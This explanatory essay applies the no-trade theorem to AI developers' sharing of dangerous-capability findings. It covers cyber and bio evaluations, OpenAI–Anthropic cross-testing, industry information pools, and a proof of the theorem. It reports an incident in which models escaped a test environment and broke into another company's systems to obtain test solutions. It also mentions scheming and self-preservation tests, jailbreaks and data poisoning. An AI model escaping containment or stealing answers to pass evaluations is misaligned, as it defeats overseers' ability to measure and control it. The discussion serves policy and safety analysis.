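# The no-trade theorem and the exchange of dangerous-capability findings between AI developers

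## Capability findings and the ways they can change hands

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved what economists now call the no-trade theorem. If rational traders have already divided their goods and risks so that no further deal could help one of them without hurting another, private information alone gives them no reason to trade. Roughly, anyone who offers a bet based on private information gives the other side a good reason to turn it down.

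The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. For a while, only the company and a few outsiders know the results, and companies seldom sell these results to each other or swap them. Whether this is because rational people do not trade on private information, as the no-trade theorem might suggest, depends on what a company would be handing over and on what terms. People use "safety information" to mean several quite different things.

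### What developers test for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026. Developers are the companies that train these models. Evaluators are outside organisations that test the models or examine developers' claims about their safety. Some evaluators are private, and others, like the UK's AI Security Institute, belong to governments.

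Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's survey of practice, lists three main areas: automated cyberattack, AI research that the model does on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

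Some methods take much more time and money than others. A developer can give a new model a set of biology questions and compare its score with that of an older model it already judged safe enough to release. This is quick, but a quiz score is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the comparison leaves doubt, testers can look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill such as laboratory technique whose absence stops most novices, and check whether the model supplies it. The most expensive approach is to simulate a large part of the attack. Testers ask novices to work through a harmless version of the steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

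Zero Energy, which the UK's AI Security Institute made public in December 2026, is a recent cybersecurity example. It tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than an earlier one that a model had already beaten, and its designers did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result measures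 what the model can do, which may be far more than a member of the public could get it to do.

The biosecurity group SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. The model beat every human expert's score on fixed tests of expert knowledge. It also did well on tasks it had to carry out step by step, but SecureBio called that evidence less conclusive.

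A capability finding is a result of this sort that is not yet public, together with the evidence for it. The Zero Energy result for GPT-6.2 Astra was a capability finding from 13 November, when testing ended, until 1 December, when the institute published it.

Findings matter commercially because developers have tied decisions to them. Each member of the association has published a safety framework, a set of rules that names certain capabilities in advance as thresholds. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes, a model that reaches a threshold gets more scrutiny, additional safeguards, or both. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and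 that it would therefore at first give only trusted testers the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

### What people mean by safety information

The simplest case is a result on a developer's own unreleased model, held by the developer, any evaluator it has let in, and any government it has told. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing, so the public knows about the result but does not have the evidence. The fact that a model can find such a weakness and the weakness itself could in principle be shared separately. The weakness would be useful even to an attacker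 who had no model.

Such a result becomes less sensitive once the model is released. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted the information that government institutes hold by the risk of sharing it with their counterparts abroad. She put test results shared before a model's release in the most sensitive group, partly because they might leak to the developer's competitors. She put the same results, if shared after release, in a middle group to be decided case by case.

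A developer that holds a result on a rival's released model has no lasting monopoly on it, because anyone who can get access to the model can test it. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* lists the models as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse. These tests were largely about how the models behave and only loosely about dangerous abilities, so the results are similar to capability findings but not a clear example of them.

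The tests themselves can also change hands. A finding covers one question about one model, whereas a good test can produce findings about any model, including the buyer's own. Evaluators hold many of the best tests. The security firm Irregular, for example, has a suite called FrontierCyber that tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" class. Evaluators do supply developers with related materials. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the group delivered training datasets to frontier developers, with lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of the text that models learn from.

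Unlike results, tests stop being useful once a model has the answers, because its score no longer shows what it can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the solutions to the cyber test they were taking. Thurnherr points out a further risk with testing methods, which is that a technique for drawing out a model's dangerous ability to measure it also works for someone who wants to use that ability.

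A capability finding and a safeguard flaw can exist without each other, though they are easy to confuse. Zero Energy showed that a model can break into a well-defended network when nothing restrains it. A safeguard flaw lets an outsider use such an ability in the product on sale, for example through wording that gets past the filter. The holder is whoever found the flaw, who may be the developer's own tester, an evaluator or a customer. Details are risky to pass on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes general methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which a developer can mostly describe without revealing specific weak points, from particular monitoring systems or filters, whose description could show an attacker what to target. Flaws also vary widely in severity, and the industry association has proposed a scale for grading them,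 according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

Finally, a developer may have a forecast of what its next model will do. Such a forecast can draw on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, before the stage that turns it into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after that first stage. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that developers rarely share such data. Outsiders have almost no way to get it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside these companies, and sets out a plan to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access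 comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If that happens, evaluators will hold some of this information too. A forecast is also the hardest of these things for a buyer to check, since the model may not exist yet.

### How a finding can move

In a sale, one party pays another for the finding. Suppose that in mid-November 2026 a competitor had paid OpenAI for the Zero Energy results on GPT-6.2 Astra. The competitor would have learned, about two weeks before everyone else, what the model could do to a defended network.

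In a swap, a developer exchanges a finding for another finding instead of money. The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic were close to this, since each company learned something about its own models from the other's work. Both then published their reports on their blogs, where anyone could read them. Something similar happened with pretraining loss when OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's figures in November 2026 and Kaplan, "responding in kind" as he put it, published Anthropic's. Each company gave and received information, but neither kept it from anyone else.

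In a pool, members put findings into a common store and draw on what the others have put in. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes as a scheme for sharing threat intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary arrangement among its member companies, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how it works are public. A member of a pool gives up more control than a party to a swap, because it contributes without knowing exactly what it will get back or which member will make most use of its findings.

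Developers also give away a great deal of information. With a new model they usually publish a system card (also called a model card or model report), which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes as public documentation of the developer's safety testing. The card can come late. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) found that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its system card in August. Publication is also selective, as Anthropic's two announcements about cryptography in 2026 show. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. In December, the company announced weaknesses in cryptography that the internet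 relies on, but withheld its methods.

A government can take the choice away by requiring developers to report. Pistillo and Stix explain that under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model meets the law's test for "high impact capabilities" must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The regulator then gets that information regardless of what the developer might have charged for it. Much of what developers tell governments has a weaker basis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the company "aims" to share evaluation results with the authorities if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and marks it down for vague wording. The December statement on cryptography records that the two companies reported promptly to the US government, but mentions no legal duty to do so.

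The remaining possibility is a contract that pays according to the finding. Two companies might agree that one will pay the other a million dollars if an independent test shows, by a set date, that a certain model can break into a network like Zero Energy. An insurer might sell a policy that pays out on the same event. Economists call these contingent contracts because payment depends on how an uncertain fact turns out. A developer that had already run the test privately would know which side to take, and if the independent test gave the same result, it could collect without showing anyone its evidence.

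A sale, a swap or a pool gives the knowledge to someone who lacked it, whereas a bet transfers only money and the knowledge can stay with whoever had it. The behaviour that needs explaining is developers' reluctance to sell and swap. Milgrom and Stokey's proof is about people who might trade because of what they know. Whether it can also explain why companies decline to trade the knowledge itself is a separate question.

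## What developers have sold, swapped and shared so far

Developers share safety information with each other, possibly a lot of it in some categories. Most of what they have publicly described sharing concerns safeguard flaws, attackers, or models that anyone can already pay to use. There is almost no public evidence of one developer giving another an unpublished result about what an unreleased model can do.

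### Sales and swaps

In the best-documented exchanges between developers, nobody reported paying for a capability finding. This is weak evidence that no such sale has happened, because a buyer and seller who wanted secrecy would have no reason to announce a deal, and two companies could include findings in a wider partnership without outsiders knowing. It is somewhat better evidence that there is no open market like the one for software flaws, since buyers in an open market need some way to find sellers.

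The nearest thing to a swap came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as a pilot when it published its half of the results on 27 August. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the two companies tested simultaneously, so neither had to go first without knowing whether the other would reciprocate.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public programming interface, as paying customers do. The main difference from a customer's access was that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Each company therefore gave the other mostly permission, which still mattered in August 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety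 evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI allegedly broke the terms of service by having programmers use Claude while building new GPT models.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Instruction hierarchy.** A model should put its built-in rules and the developer's standing instructions above whatever a user types. In one test OpenAI hid a password in the standing instructions and tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored perfectly, and the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 on a harder version.
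- **Jailbreaks.** These are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The Claude models resisted them less well than o3 and o4-mini did, although in one scenario they came out about level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
- **Hallucination.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more things up, in a setting where no model could look anything up.
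- **Scheming.** Here OpenAI looked for deceptive behaviour, and o3 and Sonnet 4 showed the least of it. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

OpenAI warned against treating these results as a fair comparison. For one instruction-hierarchy test, its human testers had developed the attacks against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. A Claude model that did well may simply have had different weaknesses.

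Anthropic's half of the exercise came a little closer to dangerous capabilities. Engadget says it covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse, and abilities that could help a model undermine safety tests and human oversight. A result on those abilities would count as a capability finding if it concerned an unreleased model, but none of these results did. Anthropic also did not test GPT-5, a newer model than any it examined, which OpenAI had launched in early August, before the reports came out.

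It is also unclear how much either company learned from the exchange. OpenAI wrote that its own tests had already shown its reasoning models to be fairly robust, and that the problems Anthropic found broadly matched areas OpenAI was working on. It seems to have gained more from the unfamiliar test scenarios, some of which covered areas it had not prioritised. The exchange shows that two rivals can cooperate on testing when each could have learned much of the same thing alone, but it is poor evidence about whether they would swap findings that the other side had no way to discover.

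### The Frontier Model Forum's pool

AI developers have a standing arrangement for sharing capability findings, at least on paper. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has had a mandate to set up information sharing since its launch in July 2023. Before it had a formal agreement, it briefed researchers at other member firms on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about attackers. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement, announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which does not mention payment.

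The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful material in the text a model learns from). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and this category includes information about who is behind them. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as weapons development, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. Capability findings fall into this last category, so members already have a channel for sharing them with rivals.

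Members also have to limit what they do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, lists nine permitted uses:

1. detecting threats
2. developing models safely
3. preparing for incidents
4. evaluating models
5. strengthening safeguards
6. safety research
7. writing internal safety policies
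8. monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
9. finding and fixing a company's own vulnerabilities

A member could, for instance, use a jailbreak that a rival had discovered to generate training data that closes the same gap in its own model. Product planning is not on the list of permitted uses, so a member that learned of a rival's unexpectedly strong cyber model could improve its own tests in response but could not use the news to decide what to build next. That limit seems hard to enforce, because people who have learned that something is possible cannot easily ignore it when they plan their own research.

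As of May 2026, six companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer did. In February, the Forum had announced plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that the six member firms have successfully shared "the covered information", which taken literally includes capabilities of concern. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and it names no capability finding. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The May brief credits the first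 year of sharing with concrete improvements at member firms but does not identify any.

The Frontier Model Forum has published no figures showing how active the pool is. Neither document gives the number of items shared, the split between the three categories, or how many of the six firms contributed. It is also unclear whether any of the information concerned an unreleased model. The dates on the Forum's page about the scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, run from the announcement on 28 March 2025 to the brief on 12 May 2026, so the public account covers nearly fourteen months.

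Members may be passing capability findings to each other and keeping quiet about it because the findings are sensitive. Or they may mostly be sharing jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and everyone gains from fixing the weakness. Sharing a finding about an unreleased model is different, because much of what a rival learns from it is how far ahead the model's developer is. The published examples fit the jailbreak explanation better, but a handful of examples chosen for a public update are not enough to settle the question.

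In the May brief, the Forum warned that a pool quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It built legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep the scheme within antitrust law. Those arrangements address some of the legal risk but do much less about the competitive risk, because the pool's members compete with one another.

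### Publishing the loss records

Developers published more revealing information at the end of 2026. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to whatever actually comes next. A model that correctly predicted every word with complete certainty would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

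*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the record covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. The three work with the evaluator METR and published their analysis two days after the data came out. They fitted a line with one bend and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. The chart also shows an internal OpenAI model, which they left out of the fit.

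Any competitor could do the same calculation and learn roughly when OpenAI's progress in pretraining sped up sharply, though not why. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Pachocki did not share that text, perhaps unavoidably, so a rival cannot run its own model on it and compare the two scores directly.

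Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published its loss curve and a second series that tracks a composite score of model capabilities. The series go back to the first Claude model in 2023 and include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale. At about the same time, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the computing power behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 says the leading labs had long treated loss curves as some of their most sensitive research information.

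These are the clearest cases of developers telling rivals about unreleased models, but they differ from trades. OpenAI published first, with no assurance that anyone would answer. Anthropic answered twelve days later, when it already had OpenAI's data and could have kept quiet. Neither took payment, and companies that had published nothing received as much as the two that had. Pachocki also wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to hold off crossing each limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. A private swap would not have served this purpose, because other companies and the public can only judge whether a developer is keeping to such a limit if they can see its numbers.

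A loss record also gives only a rough idea of a model's general strength. Unlike a capability finding, it doesn't show whether the model can break into a company network or help a novice make a pathogen. Anthropic was selective about what else it disclosed. A month before Kaplan's post, it had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers.

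### Findings that went to governments

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in internet cryptography, the most serious capability findings that any developer has acknowledged holding back. Unusually, the two rivals held similar findings at the same time. In their joint statement, they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses or whether either had shown the other its methods.

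To issue a joint statement about their findings, Anthropic and OpenAI must each have learned that the other had one, but they needed to share only the existence of a finding and perhaps its general subject. The statement indicates that the US government had both findings. The companies wrote that they had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and that the government had been referring to their discoveries when it called on 2 December for a faster move to newer encryption standards. The public account does not establish whether either company learned details of the other's work. If one did, the details could have come through officials as easily as through a direct exchange.

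The two companies had good reasons to go to the government first. Neither could protect the internet by fixing its own products, because the flaws are in mathematics that other people's systems rely on. The finding would also do more good if defenders could act before attackers worked it out. Both companies have kept the methods secret while moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

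They appear to have reported by choice. When the law requires developers to disclose information, it goes to a regulator or to the public, and rivals get it only if it is made public. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to manage those risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models that they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

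A published safety framework shows competitors what a company will test for, but not what the tests found. The California fine may even discourage firm promises about sharing. A developer that writes "we will notify other developers" can be fined for breaking that promise, and it can avoid the risk by writing "we may" instead.

Duties to report incidents are also a poor fit for capability findings. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as one-way, from a company to an authority, and triggered by a specific event such as a security breach. A test result showing that a model could attack a network is not obviously an incident, since nothing has happened yet. The Forum argued that voluntary sharing is better suited to such early warnings. It added that companies would "rationally limit" what they shared in a pool if sharing something there could trigger a duty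 to report it. The Forum's members have an interest in lighter reporting rules, but the worry is reasonable.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* attributes the plan to people familiar with it, who expected the body to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside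 the Trump administration. Nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

None of these reported tasks involves passing one member's findings to another. Common testing standards could still help such exchanges, because a company can more easily interpret a result from a test it also uses than one from a private test it has never seen.

### What developers have committed to in writing

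Outsiders can't see most actual exchanges, but they can examine what developers have promised. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than discretionary wording. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another first scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

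Two of the criteria concern sharing. One is whether the developer will give its evaluation results to the public and the relevant authorities, and the other is whether it will share information with industry peers and government bodies.

| Developer | In the Forum's pool, May 2026 | Evaluation results to public and authorities | Information to peers and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 90% | 90% |
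| G42 | No | 25% | 90% |
| Amazon | Yes | 25% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | No | 50% | 50% |
| Meta | Yes | 25% | 25% |
| Cohere | No | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | No | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 75% | 10% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 75% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | No | 0% | 0% |

The scores for sharing with peers and governments are low, with a median of 25%, and are a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI scored 10%, yet it had signed the Forum's agreement, tested models jointly with Anthropic, and would later be the first to publish its loss record. Microsoft got the same score, even though elsewhere in the study the SaferAI researchers credited it with apparently sharing substantial detail about its safeguards with the Forum. This is partly because the researchers rated only the text of each framework, and a company could share much more or much less than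 its framework describes.

A developer can also score well without promising rivals very much, because the criterion counts sharing with peers and sharing with governments together. G42, an Emirati company, earned its 90% by committing to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the government of the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. Amazon's commitment concerns patterns of attack and how to respond to them. Anthropic's commitment comes closest to covering capability findings. The company undertook to share potential chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities of concern with organisations such as government AI institutes and the Forum. That promise comes from the May 2025 version of its framework. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and the scores do not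 reflect the new one.

None of the twelve developers in the study committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Each could therefore still block an evaluator's report, which is one of the few ways a rival could learn of a capability finding without being told by the developer.

Developers appear to exchange least when it comes to unpublished capability findings on unreleased models. Public accounts describe no sale or private swap of such findings, and the Forum has not listed them among the things its members have pooled, although confidential exchanges could have taken place. Developers share more about safeguard flaws and attackers, at least among the Forum's six members, but the volume is unknown. They also publish a good deal about models they have released, and two have now published loss records that include unreleased models. Any explanation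 for the gap has to fit the fact that these companies will give a rival a jailbreak for free and report a break in internet cryptography to the government, but do not appear to sell each other their test results.

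## The no-trade theorem and its proof

The no-trade theorem is one possible explanation for this gap. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) begins with a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. If the report is good, the price of grain will probably fall once everyone hears the news, so he could try to sell grain futures, which are contracts to deliver grain later at a price agreed now. But a sensible buyer will wonder why he is selling. The theorem is based on that suspicion, and the economist Milton Harris called it the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him.

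### What the traders know

A state of the world describes everything that matters to the traders and everything they might observe. Milgrom and Stokey split it into two parts. The payoff-relevant part, θ, covers facts that affect what people own or want, such as whether the harvest fails. The signal, *x*, covers observations that don't directly change anyone's wealth but may be evidence about θ. For example, in the state "the harvest fails, and the trader's report was encouraging", θ is the failed harvest and *x* is the encouraging report. A signal is private if only one trader sees it.

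A trader's information partition sorts the possible states into groups, and the trader learns only which group contains the true state. Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is 4, so his groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. In *Knowledge and Equilibrium* (Levin, 2006), a person knows a fact if it holds in every state she considers possible. If the number is 1, Ann knows that it is below 3, and Bob knows only that it is below 4.

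Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student announces it, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end.

Nobody can check an endless list of statements one by one. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave an equivalent definition that takes a finite number of steps when there are finitely many states. Start from the true state and mark every state that somebody cannot rule out. From each marked state, mark every state that somebody could not rule out if that one were true, and continue until there is nothing new to mark. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all the marked states. (In the technical vocabulary,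 the marked states form one cell of the "meet" of the partitions.)

Suppose the number is 1. Ann cannot rule out 2. If it were 2, Bob could not rule out 3, and if it were 3, Ann could not rule out 4. The procedure therefore marks all four states. Ann and Bob both know that the number is not 4, but this is not common knowledge, because Bob thinks it might be 3, in which case Ann would think it might be 4.

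### What the traders want and believe

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. If her satisfaction is the square root of her wealth, a sure $100 gives her 10 units, whereas an even chance of $200 or nothing gives her about 7.1 on average. Weak risk aversion also includes indifference to risk, which strict risk aversion rules out.

An allocation is a list of what each person gets in each state. It is Pareto-optimal if no change would help one person without hurting another. Suppose two risk-averse farmers both think wet and dry years are equally likely. One harvests 100 tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry year, and the other does the reverse. This allocation is not Pareto-optimal, because both would rather pool their crops and take 50 tonnes each whatever the weather. Once they agree to do that, any further change that helps one hurts the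 other.

People have concordant beliefs if they agree on how likely each signal is in each payoff-relevant state, even if they disagree on how likely those states are. In symbols, *p*₁(*x* | θ) = *p*₂(*x* | θ) for every *x* and θ. Suppose one doctor thinks that 1% of patients have a certain disease and another thinks 10% do. They agree that a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the first doctor puts the chance of disease at about 15% and the second at about 67%. Both have multiplied their odds by 18, because they agree on how likely a positive result is in sick and in healthy patients.

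### The theorem

In the model, each trader has a utility function, prior beliefs, an information partition and an endowment, which is what they own in each payoff-relevant state θ. A trade is a set of transfers among the traders. It is feasible if the traders together receive no more of any good than they give up, and no trader ends up with a negative amount of anything. The theorem covers only trades whose transfers depend on θ alone, such as a bet on the harvest, so it does not cover the sale of a crop report.

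The theorem needs five premises:

1. **Risk aversion.** Every trader is at least weakly risk-averse.
2. **An efficient start.** Given what the traders believed before they received any signals, the starting allocation is Pareto-optimal: no feasible trade that depends on θ alone could improve on it.
3. **Concordant beliefs.** The traders agree on how likely each signal is in each payoff-relevant state.
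4. **Common knowledge of the trade.** When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as well as not trading.
5. **No other use for information.** Signals do not change what anyone owns or wants, and traders cannot use them to produce something better.

If all five hold, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If everyone is strictly risk-averse, they do not trade at all.

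*Trade and Information* (Morris, 2009) lists the first four premises. Milgrom and Stokey assume the fifth by modeling a pure exchange economy, where people can trade goods but not produce more of them.

Premise 2 allows traders to disagree before they receive any private information. A farmer who fears a drought and a merchant who does not may well want to bet on the weather. The premise requires that they have already made every such bet that suits them both, as they would have if they had earlier traded on complete, competitive markets. The theorem is about whether a private report that arrives afterwards gives them a reason to trade again.

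Premise 4 depends on the traders' rationality. In economics, traders have rational expectations if they draw the right conclusions from prices and other people's behaviour, and can count on everyone else to do the same. Milgrom and Stokey argue that when such traders agree on a voluntary trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is acceptable to everyone.

### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that all the premises hold, that a trade *t* is acceptable to everyone, and that at least one trader expects to gain from it. Let *R* be the set of states that Aumann's procedure marks, starting from the true one. Since the trade's acceptability is common knowledge, every trader must find it acceptable in every state in *R*. For each trader *i* and each state ω in *R*,

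Eᵢ[Uᵢ(θ, eᵢ + tᵢ) | Pᵢ(ω)] ≥ Eᵢ[Uᵢ(θ, eᵢ) | Pᵢ(ω)].

Here eᵢ is the trader's endowment, tᵢ is what the trader receives or gives up, Uᵢ is the trader's utility function, and Pᵢ(ω) is what the trader knows in state ω. In words, the trade looks at least as good to the trader as no trade, whatever the trader has learned.

Let *t*\* be a contract that carries out *t* if the true state is in *R* and does nothing otherwise. Suppose we offer the traders this contract before any signals arrive. *R* consists of whole groups from each trader's partition, and in each of those groups the trader expects to do at least as well with the trade as without it. The same must therefore hold on average across the groups. Outside *R*, the contract changes nothing. So every trader would have been willing to sign *t*\* in advance, and at least one would have expected to gain. The argument no longer depends on the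 traders' private information. In Morris's version of this step, an agent who is willing to trade on a common knowledge event would still be willing if that event were the only thing they knew.

This does not yet contradict premise 2, because *t*\* may depend on signals as well as on θ, and premise 2 only rules out improvements that depend on θ alone. Milgrom and Stokey get around this by averaging over the signals. They replace *t*\* with a contract *t*\*\* that pays, for each θ, the average of what *t*\* would have paid. Since *t* itself depends only on θ, this comes to

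*t*\*\*(θ) = *t*(θ) × *p*(*R* | θ).

The new contract is the original trade scaled down by the probability, given θ, that the true state is in *R*. Because beliefs are concordant (premise 3), everyone uses the same probability, so the payments still balance. Everyone likes *t*\*\* at least as well as *t*\*, since *t*\*\* replaces an uncertain payment with its average and everyone is risk-averse (premise 1).

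The traders now have a feasible contract that depends only on θ, leaves nobody worse off than under the starting allocation, and makes somebody better off. Premise 2 rules out any such contract, so nobody can have expected to gain from *t*.

The last step is to show that strictly risk-averse traders do not trade even when they are indifferent. If they did, they could carry out half of *t*\*\* instead. A strictly risk-averse person who is indifferent between two different positions prefers the point halfway between them, so the half-sized contract would make somebody better off, again contradicting premise 2.

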